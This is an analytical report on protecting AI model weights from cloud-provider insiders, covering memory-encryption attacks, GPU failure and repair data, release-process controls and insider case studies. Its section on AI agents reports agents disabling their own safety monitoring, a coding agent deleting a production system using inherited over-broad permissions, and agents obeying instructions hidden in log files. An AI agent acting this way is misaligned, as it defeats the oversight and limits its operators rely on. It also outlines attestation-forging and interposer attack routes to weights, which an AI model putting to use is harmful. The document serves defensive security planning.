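Confidential computing protects best against an operator who works remotely. On a server with up-to-date Intel processors, none of the attacks described here would let that operator read the weights unless someone fitted a device to a server. AMD's recent record is worse, so a tenant on AMD servers has more reason to worry about its provider's root users.

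Memory encryption protects much less well against someone who can reach the rack. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors as possible attackers, and technicians routinely open servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry definition under which confidential computing should make such an attack uneconomic. With a $159 device, the attack is clearly economic given what a leading model costs to train, although it still takes considerable skill and the attacker risks getting caught.

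A thief may not need to touch the server that runs the model. An operator could copy the encrypted weights from storage while an accomplice extracts an attestation key from a server that the accomplice owns. The accomplice could then use that key to forge an attestation report, send it to the tenant's key service, and receive the key that decrypts the weights. To prevent this, the service should release keys only to specific processors that the tenant knows are in a secure data centre, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. The tenant then depends on the provider to identify those processors honestly and guard them well.

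The interposer attacks that threaten current servers require control of the host's software and physical access to its memory. At a GPU cloud where the same person can log in as root and visit the racks, an attacker could get both by bribing that one person. If nobody can log in to the host, a technician who fits an interposer still needs a way to control the software, and a remote operator needs both a way in and an accomplice at the rack. The weights are therefore safer if a provider that uses confidential computing also removes root access.

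## Whether GPU failures require people to log in to hosts

Large GPU clusters break constantly, and the main argument for giving operations staff root access is that somebody has to fix them. In most published accounts, though, software finds the faulty server, removes it and restarts the job. People examine the server later, when it no longer needs to hold the model weights.

### How often GPU clusters fail

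The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for maintenance or changes to the run, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

The run used about 21.2 million GPU-hours in that period (16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours), so it had one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. This assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that this was roughly true on Meta's larger research cluster for jobs using 32 to 4,096 GPUs.

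Newer figures are broadly similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The paper says a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 18 minutes. At the measured rate, with eight GPUs per server, it would fail about every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute figure may include extra failures expected at the larger scale. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that network link failures alone could stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour, even if the average link lasted five years.

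Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 B200s, a more recent GPU, which had 17 failures in 55 days in late 2025. At the University of Illinois, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, compared A100s with H100s on a shared research system. These studies count different things, which makes a large difference to the rates:

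| Cluster | Period | What counted as a failure | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruption of the run | 3.8 |
| Meta, larger research cluster, 16,000 A100s | 11 months | Loss of a job on more than 128 GPUs because of a server fault | 6.5 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster, 8,000 A100s | 11 months | The same | 2.3 |
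| Meta, later training job, about 32,000 GPUs | Not given | Interruption of the job | 2.3 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 55 days | Hardware failure, unreachable server or serious slowdown | 4.9 |
| Illinois, 448 A100s | 895 days | Serious GPU error in the system logs | 156 |
| Illinois, 608 H100s | 146 days | The same | 82 |

The rates for large training jobs are within a factor of three of each other. The Illinois rates are far higher because the researchers counted error messages, many of which had little to do with broken hardware. About 98% of the jobs that failed around the time of a GPU error had hit a type of memory error that buggy user code can also cause.

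The largest failure count in this literature has a similar problem. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 38,236 failures with a clear error message in three months, across a whole platform that ran 778,135 training jobs. The count includes programs that ran out of memory or disk space, and a provider's engineers can't fix a customer's buggy program by logging in to the host.

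### How many failures need a person

Meta says that the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would need it about once every three days.

This figure counts manual interventions to keep the training job running and leaves out hardware repairs. When automation removed a faulty server and restarted the run, somebody may still have had to repair the server. The run had about six hardware-related interruptions a day, which would scale to about 37 a day on 100,000 GPUs. A cluster that size could therefore keep a repair team busy even if the training job rarely needed manual intervention.

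Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the closest data on the newest systems. The company trained its model on about 10,500 GB300s, which NVIDIA sells in racks that link 72 GPUs. In one deployment, automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. The cloud provider fixed power faults, which usually requires work on equipment, not on a host's operating system. Automation left a much larger share of failures unresolved than in the Llama 3 run, though the two companies may have counted failures differently.

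Automation did less well on Lablup's cluster. When a job failed, the software restarted it repeatedly, and this eventually worked in 4 of 12 cases. Manual recovery succeeded only 12.5% of the time, although people may have dealt with the harder failures. The typical downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. Automatic restarts failed partly because the job needed 60 working servers and the cluster had only three spares, a shortage that logging in to a host would not fix.

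### What each step of a repair takes

| Step | What it usually takes |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting the fault | Automation |
| Draining the server, which means moving work off it | Automation |
| Resetting a GPU or rebooting the server | A fixed command, which software can send |
| Diagnosing the cause | Automated tests, and sometimes a shell |
| Updating firmware or drivers | Automation, after engineers have chosen and tested the update |
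| Replacing a part | A technician, who doesn't need root |

Meta's research clusters check every server every five minutes. If a check finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that the server can no longer reach, the scheduling software removes the server immediately and restarts its jobs elsewhere. For a minor fault, it waits until the current job ends before removing the server. ByteDance's software can detect a lost GPU in about 10 seconds. GPU clouds such as CoreWeave automate this too.

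Resets are easy to turn into fixed commands because NVIDIA's driver reports faults as numbered codes, and NVIDIA recommends a response to each. On Lablup's cluster, the response to a bad memory access is to restart the program, the response to a failed link between GPUs is to reset the GPU, and the response to a GPU that has dropped off its connection is to reboot the server. None of these responses requires anyone to read a file on the host. AWS's maintenance commands already include a reset.

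### Diagnosing faults

The best argument for shell access is diagnosis, because some faults produce no useful error message. On Lablup's cluster, fault codes identified the server and the time in only 10 of 21 failures. In some of the other 11, servers kept working but ran slowly. The operators noticed these slowdowns only by comparing the speeds of different sessions, since their software didn't record the speed of each training step.

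Meta has automated much of this work. Its software collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPU the others are waiting for. To test it, Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang. The software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and produced a short list of possible servers in the rest.

ByteDance often postpones the search for the exact cause of a failure. Its software compares what the training processes were doing when a job stopped, then removes the whole group of machines that looks abnormal. In one case, it removed six machines and restarted the job on spares. Stress tests over several days then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. ByteDance accepts that it will remove some healthy machines this way, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle while engineers investigate would cost more.

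This approach also suits a provider that wants to protect weights. After a server leaves the job, the provider can clear its memory and drives before any engineer logs in. The engineer can then use a root shell for days without being able to copy the weights. They could still tamper with the firmware, so the provider would have to verify it before returning the server to a tenant.

Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, is harder to handle. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed it for six interruptions of the Llama 3 run, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. On Meta's later job, numerical problems of this kind caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

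In one of those investigations, Meta's engineers found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of about 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such an investigation requires access to the weights, or at least to measurements of them. On a rented cluster, the tenant's engineers can do that analysis and tell the provider which server to remove.

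ByteDance's procedure for finding a corrupting machine doesn't depend on an engineer's intuition. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty.

1. The software divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive numbers and runs a smaller version of the training job on each group. The error appears in the group containing machines 12 to 15.
2. It regroups the machines so that each group contains every sixth number, and runs the job again. This time the error appears in the group containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19.
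3. Only machine 13 was in both faulty groups, so the software removes it.

Wan and colleagues report that only 1.23% of failures in 19 large training jobs required this procedure. Among simpler measures, removing a machine that had failed a check resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and going back to an earlier version of the training code resolved 9%.

The procedure runs the tenant's own training code, so the tenant should control it. Using random weights instead of the real ones would make the procedure safer but might miss some faults. Wan and colleagues say that some corruption depends on the numbers the chip is processing, so a fault that appears with the real weights could disappear with random ones.

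### Faults nobody has seen before

Lablup describes a fault that appeared only when the cluster ran at full size. Loading the training data should have taken minutes but took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. Each server's storage traffic looked normal, but together 60 servers were making so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files.

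A small set of debugging machines like AWS's would have missed this fault. The engineers found the mismatch by putting measurements from the application, scheduler, network and storage on the same timeline, rather than by exploring one server with a root shell. They then reorganised the data files and changed the storage settings, which cut the loading time to under eight minutes. Good measurements can therefore replace some logins, if engineers are already collecting them when the fault occurs.

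Faults in drivers and firmware also tend to affect many servers at once. In late 2023, a driver bug was the main cause of failures on Meta's larger research cluster until Meta fixed it. Logging in to repair servers one at a time would have been a poor way to fix such a bug. *TrainMover* (2024) notes that new training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches, and firmware and driver updates. During the Llama 3 run, Meta automated firmware and operating system upgrades, which interrupted training at least once a day. People still had to write and approve those updates, but they didn't need a login on each host to install them.

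### Technicians and vendor engineers

Some repairs require a person to physically work on the server. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 servers in Meta's two research clusters that kept causing failures after passing the ordinary checks. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (28%), memory modules (21%) and internal connections (15%). Removing these servers cut the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%.

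Physical replacement can be rare. The Illinois system replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) says that IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

A technician needs to know which part to replace, and automated tests can check the server afterwards. Neither step requires the technician to have root access. Lambda's physical-only service and OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave already separate hardware repair from control of the operating system on standard servers.

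Rack-scale machines could make repairs more disruptive. Kokolis and colleagues predicted in 2024 that NVIDIA's GB200 would make the rack, rather than the server, the unit of repair. If replacing one part means stopping all 72 GPUs in a rack, a provider has more reason to try fixing the problem through a shell first. It could instead reserve more spare racks, which would be expensive but much safer for the weights.

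Engineers from the companies that make the equipment may also want access. Kokolis and colleagues thank NVIDIA's teams in Israel for helping to diagnose failures and slow network connections on Meta's clusters. NVIDIA and the storage company VAST Data were among five organisations that shared a monitoring system on Lablup's cluster. Because vendor engineers know the hardware best, a provider that refused their help could be slower to solve its hardest problems.

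The vendor's engineers don't work for the provider, so a promise that none of the provider's own staff can log in may not cover them. The provider could give them measurements and let them test drained servers, as it would with its own engineers. It should be more careful about sending them copies of a server's memory, because the copies might contain weights and the vendor might keep them for years.

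### Parts that leave the data centre

A faulty GPU is fairly safe to return to its manufacturer because its main memory loses its contents without power. A drive keeps its data, which may include checkpoints if the training software saves them on the servers themselves. ByteDance's software does, and it also puts backup copies on other machines so that a job can restart quickly. One drive would usually hold only part of a large model, but a thief who could collect discarded drives might be able to assemble the whole model.

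Broken drives can also be hard to erase. On Meta's later training job, a firmware bug made some drives switch to read-only mode. A technician can't overwrite a drive in that state, but someone might still be able to read it. If the drive is encrypted and its key is stored elsewhere, the provider can destroy the key. Otherwise it should destroy the drive, as Lambda's contractor does, even if that means giving up a replacement under warranty.

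Other parts can store secrets too. A returned main board may contain passwords for its baseboard management controller (BMC), which would be dangerous if the provider used the same passwords on other servers. A refurbished part may arrive with firmware that somebody outside the provider has changed, so the provider should check the firmware before the server runs a tenant's work.

### How much of the access comes from immature tools

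When a GPU's control processor stopped responding, the fault required a reset at both Illinois and Lablup, but only Illinois relied on a person to arrange it. Illinois staff had to drain and reboot the server manually, which took 23 hours in one case. Lablup's rules for the same fault code automatically isolate the server and move the job to a spare.

Poor monitoring can also prolong a simple fault. While Illinois was testing its system, one GPU produced memory errors for 17 days because nothing alerted staff that it needed a reset. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about a family of language models trained on a new cluster, says the team had to resubmit the job manually after every error. It adds that ordinary scheduling software could reduce this work.

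The case for staff access is stronger when the hardware is new. Wan and colleagues say that diagnostic tools often lag behind new GPUs, and that NVIDIA's own tool caught only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters. The tool also once caused a fault by removing a speed limit that engineers had set. Wan and colleagues expect fewer workarounds to be needed as the tools improve.

However, NVIDIA keeps releasing new generations, so some tools may always be immature. The common faults also change, so a list of commands written for last year's faults will have gaps. At Illinois, A100s mostly had trouble with their control hardware, while H100s had trouble with their memory. On Meta's training jobs, faults in devices connected to the main board went from negligible to 18% of interruptions between one version of the system and the next.

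A provider can reduce this problem by letting engineers use a shell while they test new servers, before any tenant's weights arrive, and later on drained servers. The main cost is spare capacity. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s and found that it would need about 5% more GPUs if a failed server took 2.2 hours to recover, or 2% more if it took five minutes. They estimated that the extra 5% would cost over $1 million a month for a cluster of 1,000 servers. That gives a small GPU cloud a strong commercial reason to let engineers log in and fix live machines quickly, but the access is not technically necessary.

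Some faults will still appear only while the real job is running. If every case like Meta's three needed a root shell, a 100,000-GPU cluster would need one root session about every three days. If people had to step in as often as they did in Reflection AI's deployment, it might need about five a day, though some of those would be for power faults that nobody fixes with a shell. At either rate, a provider could have a second engineer approve and watch each session, and could ask the tenant to do the same. Neither rate seems to justify giving a whole operations team constant root access.

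## Where insider power goes when operator logins are removed

One objection to removing operator logins is that it only moves power from operators to the engineers who write, sign and release host software. A malicious update could read model weights as easily as a person with root access can, and on thousands of machines.

Those engineers do have this power. AWS can update the firmware on its Nitro Cards with almost no effect on tenants' work, so a tenant probably wouldn't notice a malicious update. The group may not be small, since AWS says that teams of engineers around the world develop the Nitro software.

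Even when operators have root, the people who write and release a provider's host software have another route to the weights. Removing operator logins makes that existing route more important because it closes the other one. A provider that replaces logins with maintenance commands also has more software of its own to protect.

### From a code change to the fleet

A host update goes through roughly the following steps, based on AWS's account of Nitro and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes how Google controls the software it runs. A dishonest employee could interfere at any step.

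1. An engineer writes the change. Acting alone, they could include a deliberate flaw that looks like an honest mistake.
2. Colleagues review it. Google requires at least one reviewer besides the author, so two people acting together could approve openly malicious code. AWS requires two reviewers, one of them an engineer with long experience of EC2, so the author would have to recruit or fool both.
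3. The change may include code from outside the company. Google says it often can't apply the same review to every change that outside developers make. An accomplice could plant a flaw in that code for an employee to import.
4. A build system turns the code into a program. One administrator of this system might be able to add instructions that appear nowhere in the reviewed code.
5. The release system signs the program. One person who obtained the signing key could make malicious software look official.
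6. A deployment system installs the program across the fleet. One person who could bypass its checks could run software that nobody had reviewed.
7. Each host checks the signature. This catches software that somebody altered after signing, but the host will accept a malicious program if the signature is valid.

At a GPU cloud, many of the people with insider power work for other companies, because standard servers run firmware from several manufacturers. The provider can require signed firmware, but it usually can't review the code.

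### How Google checks software before it runs

Google built Binary Authorization for Borg to stop an employee from reaching users' data by running unapproved software. It also works against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

The process starts with what Google calls a verifiable build. The build system is separate from the employees who request builds, and it issues a signed certificate with each program. The certificate lists the source code and build settings and includes a fingerprint of the finished program. If somebody alters the program later, the fingerprint no longer matches.

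When an engineer asks Borg to run the program, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy for that service. By default, the policy requires both the code and its settings to have been reviewed. The controller issues the credentials the program needs to get data from other services only if the program passes this check. The check applies even if the engineer has permission to run the service, and changes to the policy also need review.

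An attacker who corrupts one part of this process may still fail. For example, Google describes a policy that requires a central build, a security scan and approval from testers. An attacker who took over the scanner would still have to get past the other two requirements.

Some services have permission to skip the check, and in an emergency a developer can override it by giving a written justification. Google then records the code and alerts its central security team and the service's owners. It also checks running programs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that break the rules. But an alert may come too late to protect model weights, because a thief could copy a 500-gigabyte model in about seven minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

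Google built these checks for programs that run on Borg and has since extended them to other environments. It doesn't say whether the checks now cover the low-level software on the hosts it rents out, which is what an AI company would most need to know.

### Why a malicious release is harder to hide

An operator with root could copy the weights in minutes and might be able to disable the session log first. An engineer who tried to steal the weights through a software release would have to wait for reviews, tests and deployment. AWS installs updates in one group of data centres at a time and automatically reverses an update that behaves abnormally. This gives colleagues time to find the malicious code before it reaches the whole fleet.

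The engineer would also leave more evidence. Review records show who wrote and approved the change. AWS logs every use of its signing key, and Google keeps source code for at least 18 months. Copies of the malicious program would remain on many hosts, at least until the next update. Anyone considering this kind of theft has to expect that investigators could identify them long afterwards.

A disguised flaw gets around much of this. The insider can let the update spread normally while an accomplice waits to exploit the flaw, and can later claim it was a mistake. Automatic reversal wouldn't help, because the flaw need not cause abnormal behaviour until someone uses it.

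Mathematical proof can rule out some of these flaws. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes 330,000 lines of proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which cover unauthorised flows of information between virtual machines. If AWS rechecks the proof before each release, an engineer could not easily add such a leak to that component without also changing the specification, and reviewers should notice that change. The rest of the host software still depends on ordinary review and testing.

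A provider might also control its code carefully but let staff change settings too freely. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, found this gap after two outages in late 2025. It released software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, according to *Code Orange* (2025). Both outages were accidents, but an insider could exploit a similar gap on a cloud host if a setting turned on a debugging tool or sent memory dumps to another machine. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update of 2026 describes a new system that releases configuration changes gradually as well.

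### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, an outside hacking group with links to the Chinese government, used one stolen key to read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, explains how the group used the key.

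When a user logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token that other services accept as proof of the user's identity. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens without anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer email. But Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, and some of the software that checked tokens didn't distinguish between the two. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any Exchange Online account.

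Rules about who may request access did not help, and a second approver could not have stopped the intruders, because they never requested access. The email service received valid tokens and treated the intruders as the owners of the accounts.

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Stopping left in place a security risk much more serious than the risk of another outage. Microsoft had no automatic system to warn staff that a key was too old.

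The Cyber Safety Review Board also criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the theft on its own. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alert. Standard logs went back only 30 days, so the attack may have begun earlier than the records show. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for how the intruders got the key, including theft by an insider, but still didn't know the answer when the board reported. A provider can't rely on logs to deter thieves unless it keeps them and someone reviews them.

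This key signed login tokens. Someone who stole a key for signing software would still need to get their program onto a host, which at AWS would probably require taking over the deployment system too. Staff access to baseboard management controllers (BMCs) makes a stolen software key more dangerous. On a standard server, an operator with BMC access can install firmware directly, so the signature may be the only obstacle.

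AWS's operators use login tokens to authorise maintenance commands even on hosts that don't allow logins. A thief who could forge these tokens might disrupt many servers, but no command would give the thief the weights. At a provider where operators can request a root shell, a thief might use a forged token to open one.

Although only AWS's automated release system can use its software key, an intruder who took over that system could still sign malicious software.

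### What strict security costs in an emergency

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a routine command to check the capacity of the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A software tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. Communications of the ACM quotes Johnny Young, a security expert from IBM's cloud division, who was alarmed that a tool could be a single point of failure.

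During an outage, Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres in person because its normal and backup networks were both down and many of its internal tools for investigating outages had stopped working (Facebook, 2021). The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was designed to resist changes even by people with physical access. These protections slowed the recovery, but the company concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

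Facebook's outage only partly supports keeping root logins. Remote accounts would have been useless while the network was down, but the engineers still needed a way to control the equipment once they arrived. A provider that removes logins should therefore plan what its technicians can do when the management system fails. Facebook regularly rehearsed large failures but had never rehearsed losing this whole network.

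Cloudflare had similar trouble during two outages in 2025, one in November that lasted about two hours and ten minutes and one in December that lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare says that both times, security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Some internal systems also depended on others that had failed.

Before the outages, only a handful of Cloudflare's staff had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using emergency access in April 2026. This should make repairs faster, but it also creates more emergency routes that an insider or a thief with stolen credentials could try to misuse.

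For an AI company, slow recovery usually costs much less than the weights are worth. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for an extra six hours would cost $1.2 million. That is under 1% of the nearly $200 million reportedly spent on computing for Google's Gemini Ultra. An outage could cost more if it cut off paying customers, but the provider can restore service, whereas nobody can reliably recover stolen weights.

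### Automation and AI agents with operators' powers

A provider that removes people's logins usually has to automate more of their work, and the automation needs credentials too. Ahner (2026), in *The GPU fleet that fixes itself*, describes a system at Nscale, a GPU cloud that is building towards several hundred thousand GPUs. The system diagnoses faulty servers within seconds and fixes many of them without anyone touching the hardware. Ahner doesn't say what privileges it has. If it could log in to every server as root, whoever controlled it would have more power than any single operator, even if no employee had a root account.

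AI agents are harder to control than ordinary automation because they use a language model to decide what to do, which makes them less predictable. Cloud providers already use them for operations. Google's agents investigate incidents and in some cases fix problems on their own, according to *AI in SRE* (Malesevic and Heiser). *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that an agent at Microsoft handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months. AbdulAziz's examples involve services for running applications, not the hosts beneath them. But one team in the examples cut its average time to contain an incident from 40.5 hours to three minutes, so providers have a strong reason to give agents more of this work.

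Unlike a human operator, an AI agent can't be bribed or pressured through threats to family, but it can misread its instructions or follow ones that an attacker has hidden in a log file. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A provider may also run many copies of the same agent, so a trick that works on one could work on the others.

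Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and rebuilt an AWS system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had inherited broader permissions from the person using it. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame and says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool. It says the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and no computing services. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* (2026), AWS says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

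According to both accounts, the permissions were too broad. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that some of its systems had not required it. The strict limits on Nitro hosts evidently didn't apply to everything AWS runs.

Google's rules for agents are meant to prevent this kind of inheritance. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues say that an agent must never work with its developer's standing credentials. It needs its own identity and should receive access only when a task requires it. To move traffic away from a group of servers, an agent has to send the request to a separate control system. That system checks that enough capacity remains and limits how often anyone, agent or person, can do this.

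Google also describes an agent that can't write its own commands and instead chooses from a fixed set of tools, such as one that restarts a program on Borg. A policy can require two people to approve a risky action. Like AWS's maintenance commands, these tools keep the weights safe as long as none of them can read a tenant's memory. Giving the agent a root shell would restore the power the provider had removed from its operators.

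AI could also weaken the release process. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that human reviewers can't keep up with the code that AI now writes, and say that some organisations are aiming for up to four times their previous productivity. If the amount of code quadrupled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, reviewers would have a quarter of the time for each change and would be more likely to miss a disguised flaw.

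Cloudflare has AI check all its code against the company's engineering rules, and requires extra human review when the AI finds a possible violation. This is safer than letting AI replace the human reviewer, because an insider with access to the AI reviewer could privately test versions of a malicious change until one passed. A provider that depends on its release process to protect weights should therefore keep qualified people reviewing its host software, even if it lets AI approve less sensitive code.

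## How much insider risk each arrangement leaves to model weights

There appears to be no publicly known case of a cloud provider's employee stealing a customer's model weights. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because AI companies have kept very valuable weights on rented servers for only a few years. A victim may also never notice a theft, since copying the weights leaves the original in place.

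Outside hackers have been more visible than insiders. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, told customers about a security breach in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) also lists a recent breach at Lightning AI, another company that hosts AI work. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes a group that offered to sell five gigabytes of what it said was source code from the French AI company Mistral. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code.

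The best evidence about insiders comes from people who took other kinds of data.

### What four insiders did

Google dismissed David Barksdale, a site reliability engineer, in July 2010 after he used his access to its internal systems to look into at least four users' accounts, according to The Register's *Google dismisses engineer who violated privacy policy* (2010). The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* reports that he used the data to harass four minors and that Google fired him after parents and children complained. Google had already fired another employee for a similar breach.

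Barksdale acted alone and had no business reason to open the accounts, so a rule requiring a colleague's approval would probably have stopped him. Google responded by spending much more time auditing its logs, which might catch the next person sooner. But a provider that reviews its logs only after a complaint would miss a theft of weights, because the theft wouldn't prompt one. Google said in 2010 that a limited number of people would always need access to its systems, and it still takes that view.

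Edward Snowden worked as a system administrator for a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to *The NSA and Snowden*, an article in Communications of the ACM, he copied up to 1.7 million secret documents and carried them out on a thumb drive. His job included moving large amounts of classified data between computers. He also used his administrative powers to get into the accounts of more senior people, and tricked at least one colleague into giving him a password.

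The article recommends two controls that would suit model weights. A second administrator would have to approve any change to an account. When an administrator moved data on a drive, software would encrypt it with another administrator's key, so the person carrying the drive couldn't read it.

The NSA adopted a two-person rule for administrators who access or move important data, and locked its server rooms so that only a team of two could enter (Schneier, *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*). HuffPost reported that the agency also planned to replace 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrators with automation. The NSA therefore chose a mix of Google's and AWS's approaches.

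*The NSA and Snowden* calculates that adding a second set of 1,000 administrators for a two-person rule would have raised the NSA's payroll by about 1%, because the agency had some 80,000 employees and contractors. Schneier warns in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. These estimates are closer than they look because the doubling applies only to the people under the rule. The percentage increase in total payroll would therefore be largest at a small GPU cloud where operations staff are a large part of the company.

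The insider case closest to AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them, and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. The trade secrets were designs, not model weights.

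Ding's job gave him legitimate access to this information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, he pasted it into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which got them past Google's leak-detection software. None of the four arrangements for cloud hosts would have stopped him, because he didn't need to log in to a host. Stricter limits on what engineers could read, or an alert about repeated uploads to a personal account, might have helped.

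A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding wanted to make money from that government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

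The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Amy Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. A sentence this short may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune from stolen weights. But the ruling described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and a court might punish a more capable thief much more severely.

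Criminals bribed customer support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for data on more than 69,000 customers, then used it to impersonate Coinbase and trick people into handing over their money. Coinbase put the cost at $180 million to $400 million, according to Fortune (2025). The newsletter writer Molly White quotes Coinbase's statement to regulators that the staff used systems they needed for their jobs, and notes that they reportedly earned under $5,000 a year. A lawsuit against TaskUs, the contractor that employed some of them, alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account (Weiss (2025), *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*), so 25 photographs would have earned a year's pay.

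The lawsuit also alleges that one employee took as many as 200 photographs in a day. A limit on how many accounts an agent could open without a customer on the line would have slowed the employee down. Support staff don't usually have a root shell, but the screens they used for ordinary work showed them what the criminals wanted. A badly designed maintenance command could similarly expose model weights to an operator who has no root shell.

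### Rating the four arrangements

The table rates how exposed a tenant's weights would be to five kinds of attacker. "High" means the attacker's ordinary powers are enough. "Medium" means they must also get past a safeguard that sometimes fails, and "low" means they would need to find a flaw in the design. The ratings are judgements based on how each arrangement works, since too few thefts are known to test them against.

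| Attacker | No operator login | Second person's approval | Standing root and BMC access | Encrypted tenant memory, staff keep root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone administrator | Low. The fixed commands can't read weights. | Medium. A colleague may approve what looks like a genuine repair. | High. Root can read the weights at any time. | Low on up-to-date Intel servers, medium on AMD, where software attacks have worked. |
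| Two colluding administrators | Low. Two people have the same commands as one. | High. One makes the request and the other approves it. | High. Either could do it alone. | The same as for one, since a second root account adds nothing. |
| Outsider with one administrator's credentials | Low. The thief gets only the fixed commands. | Medium. The thief has to fool an approver or break into a second account. | High. The credentials work at any hour. | The same as for a lone administrator. |
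| Person who releases host software | Medium. A malicious update could read weights, but reviewers may catch it. | Medium, for the same reason. | Medium, or high if one person can release software alone. | The same as for a lone administrator, provided the tenant controls the software inside the encrypted machine. |
| Data centre technician | Medium. Encrypted drives are useless to a thief, but someone could tamper with a running server. | Medium. Approval rules for logins don't cover work done by hand. | High if technicians also have root, otherwise medium. | Medium. The known attacks on current memory also need control of the host's software. |

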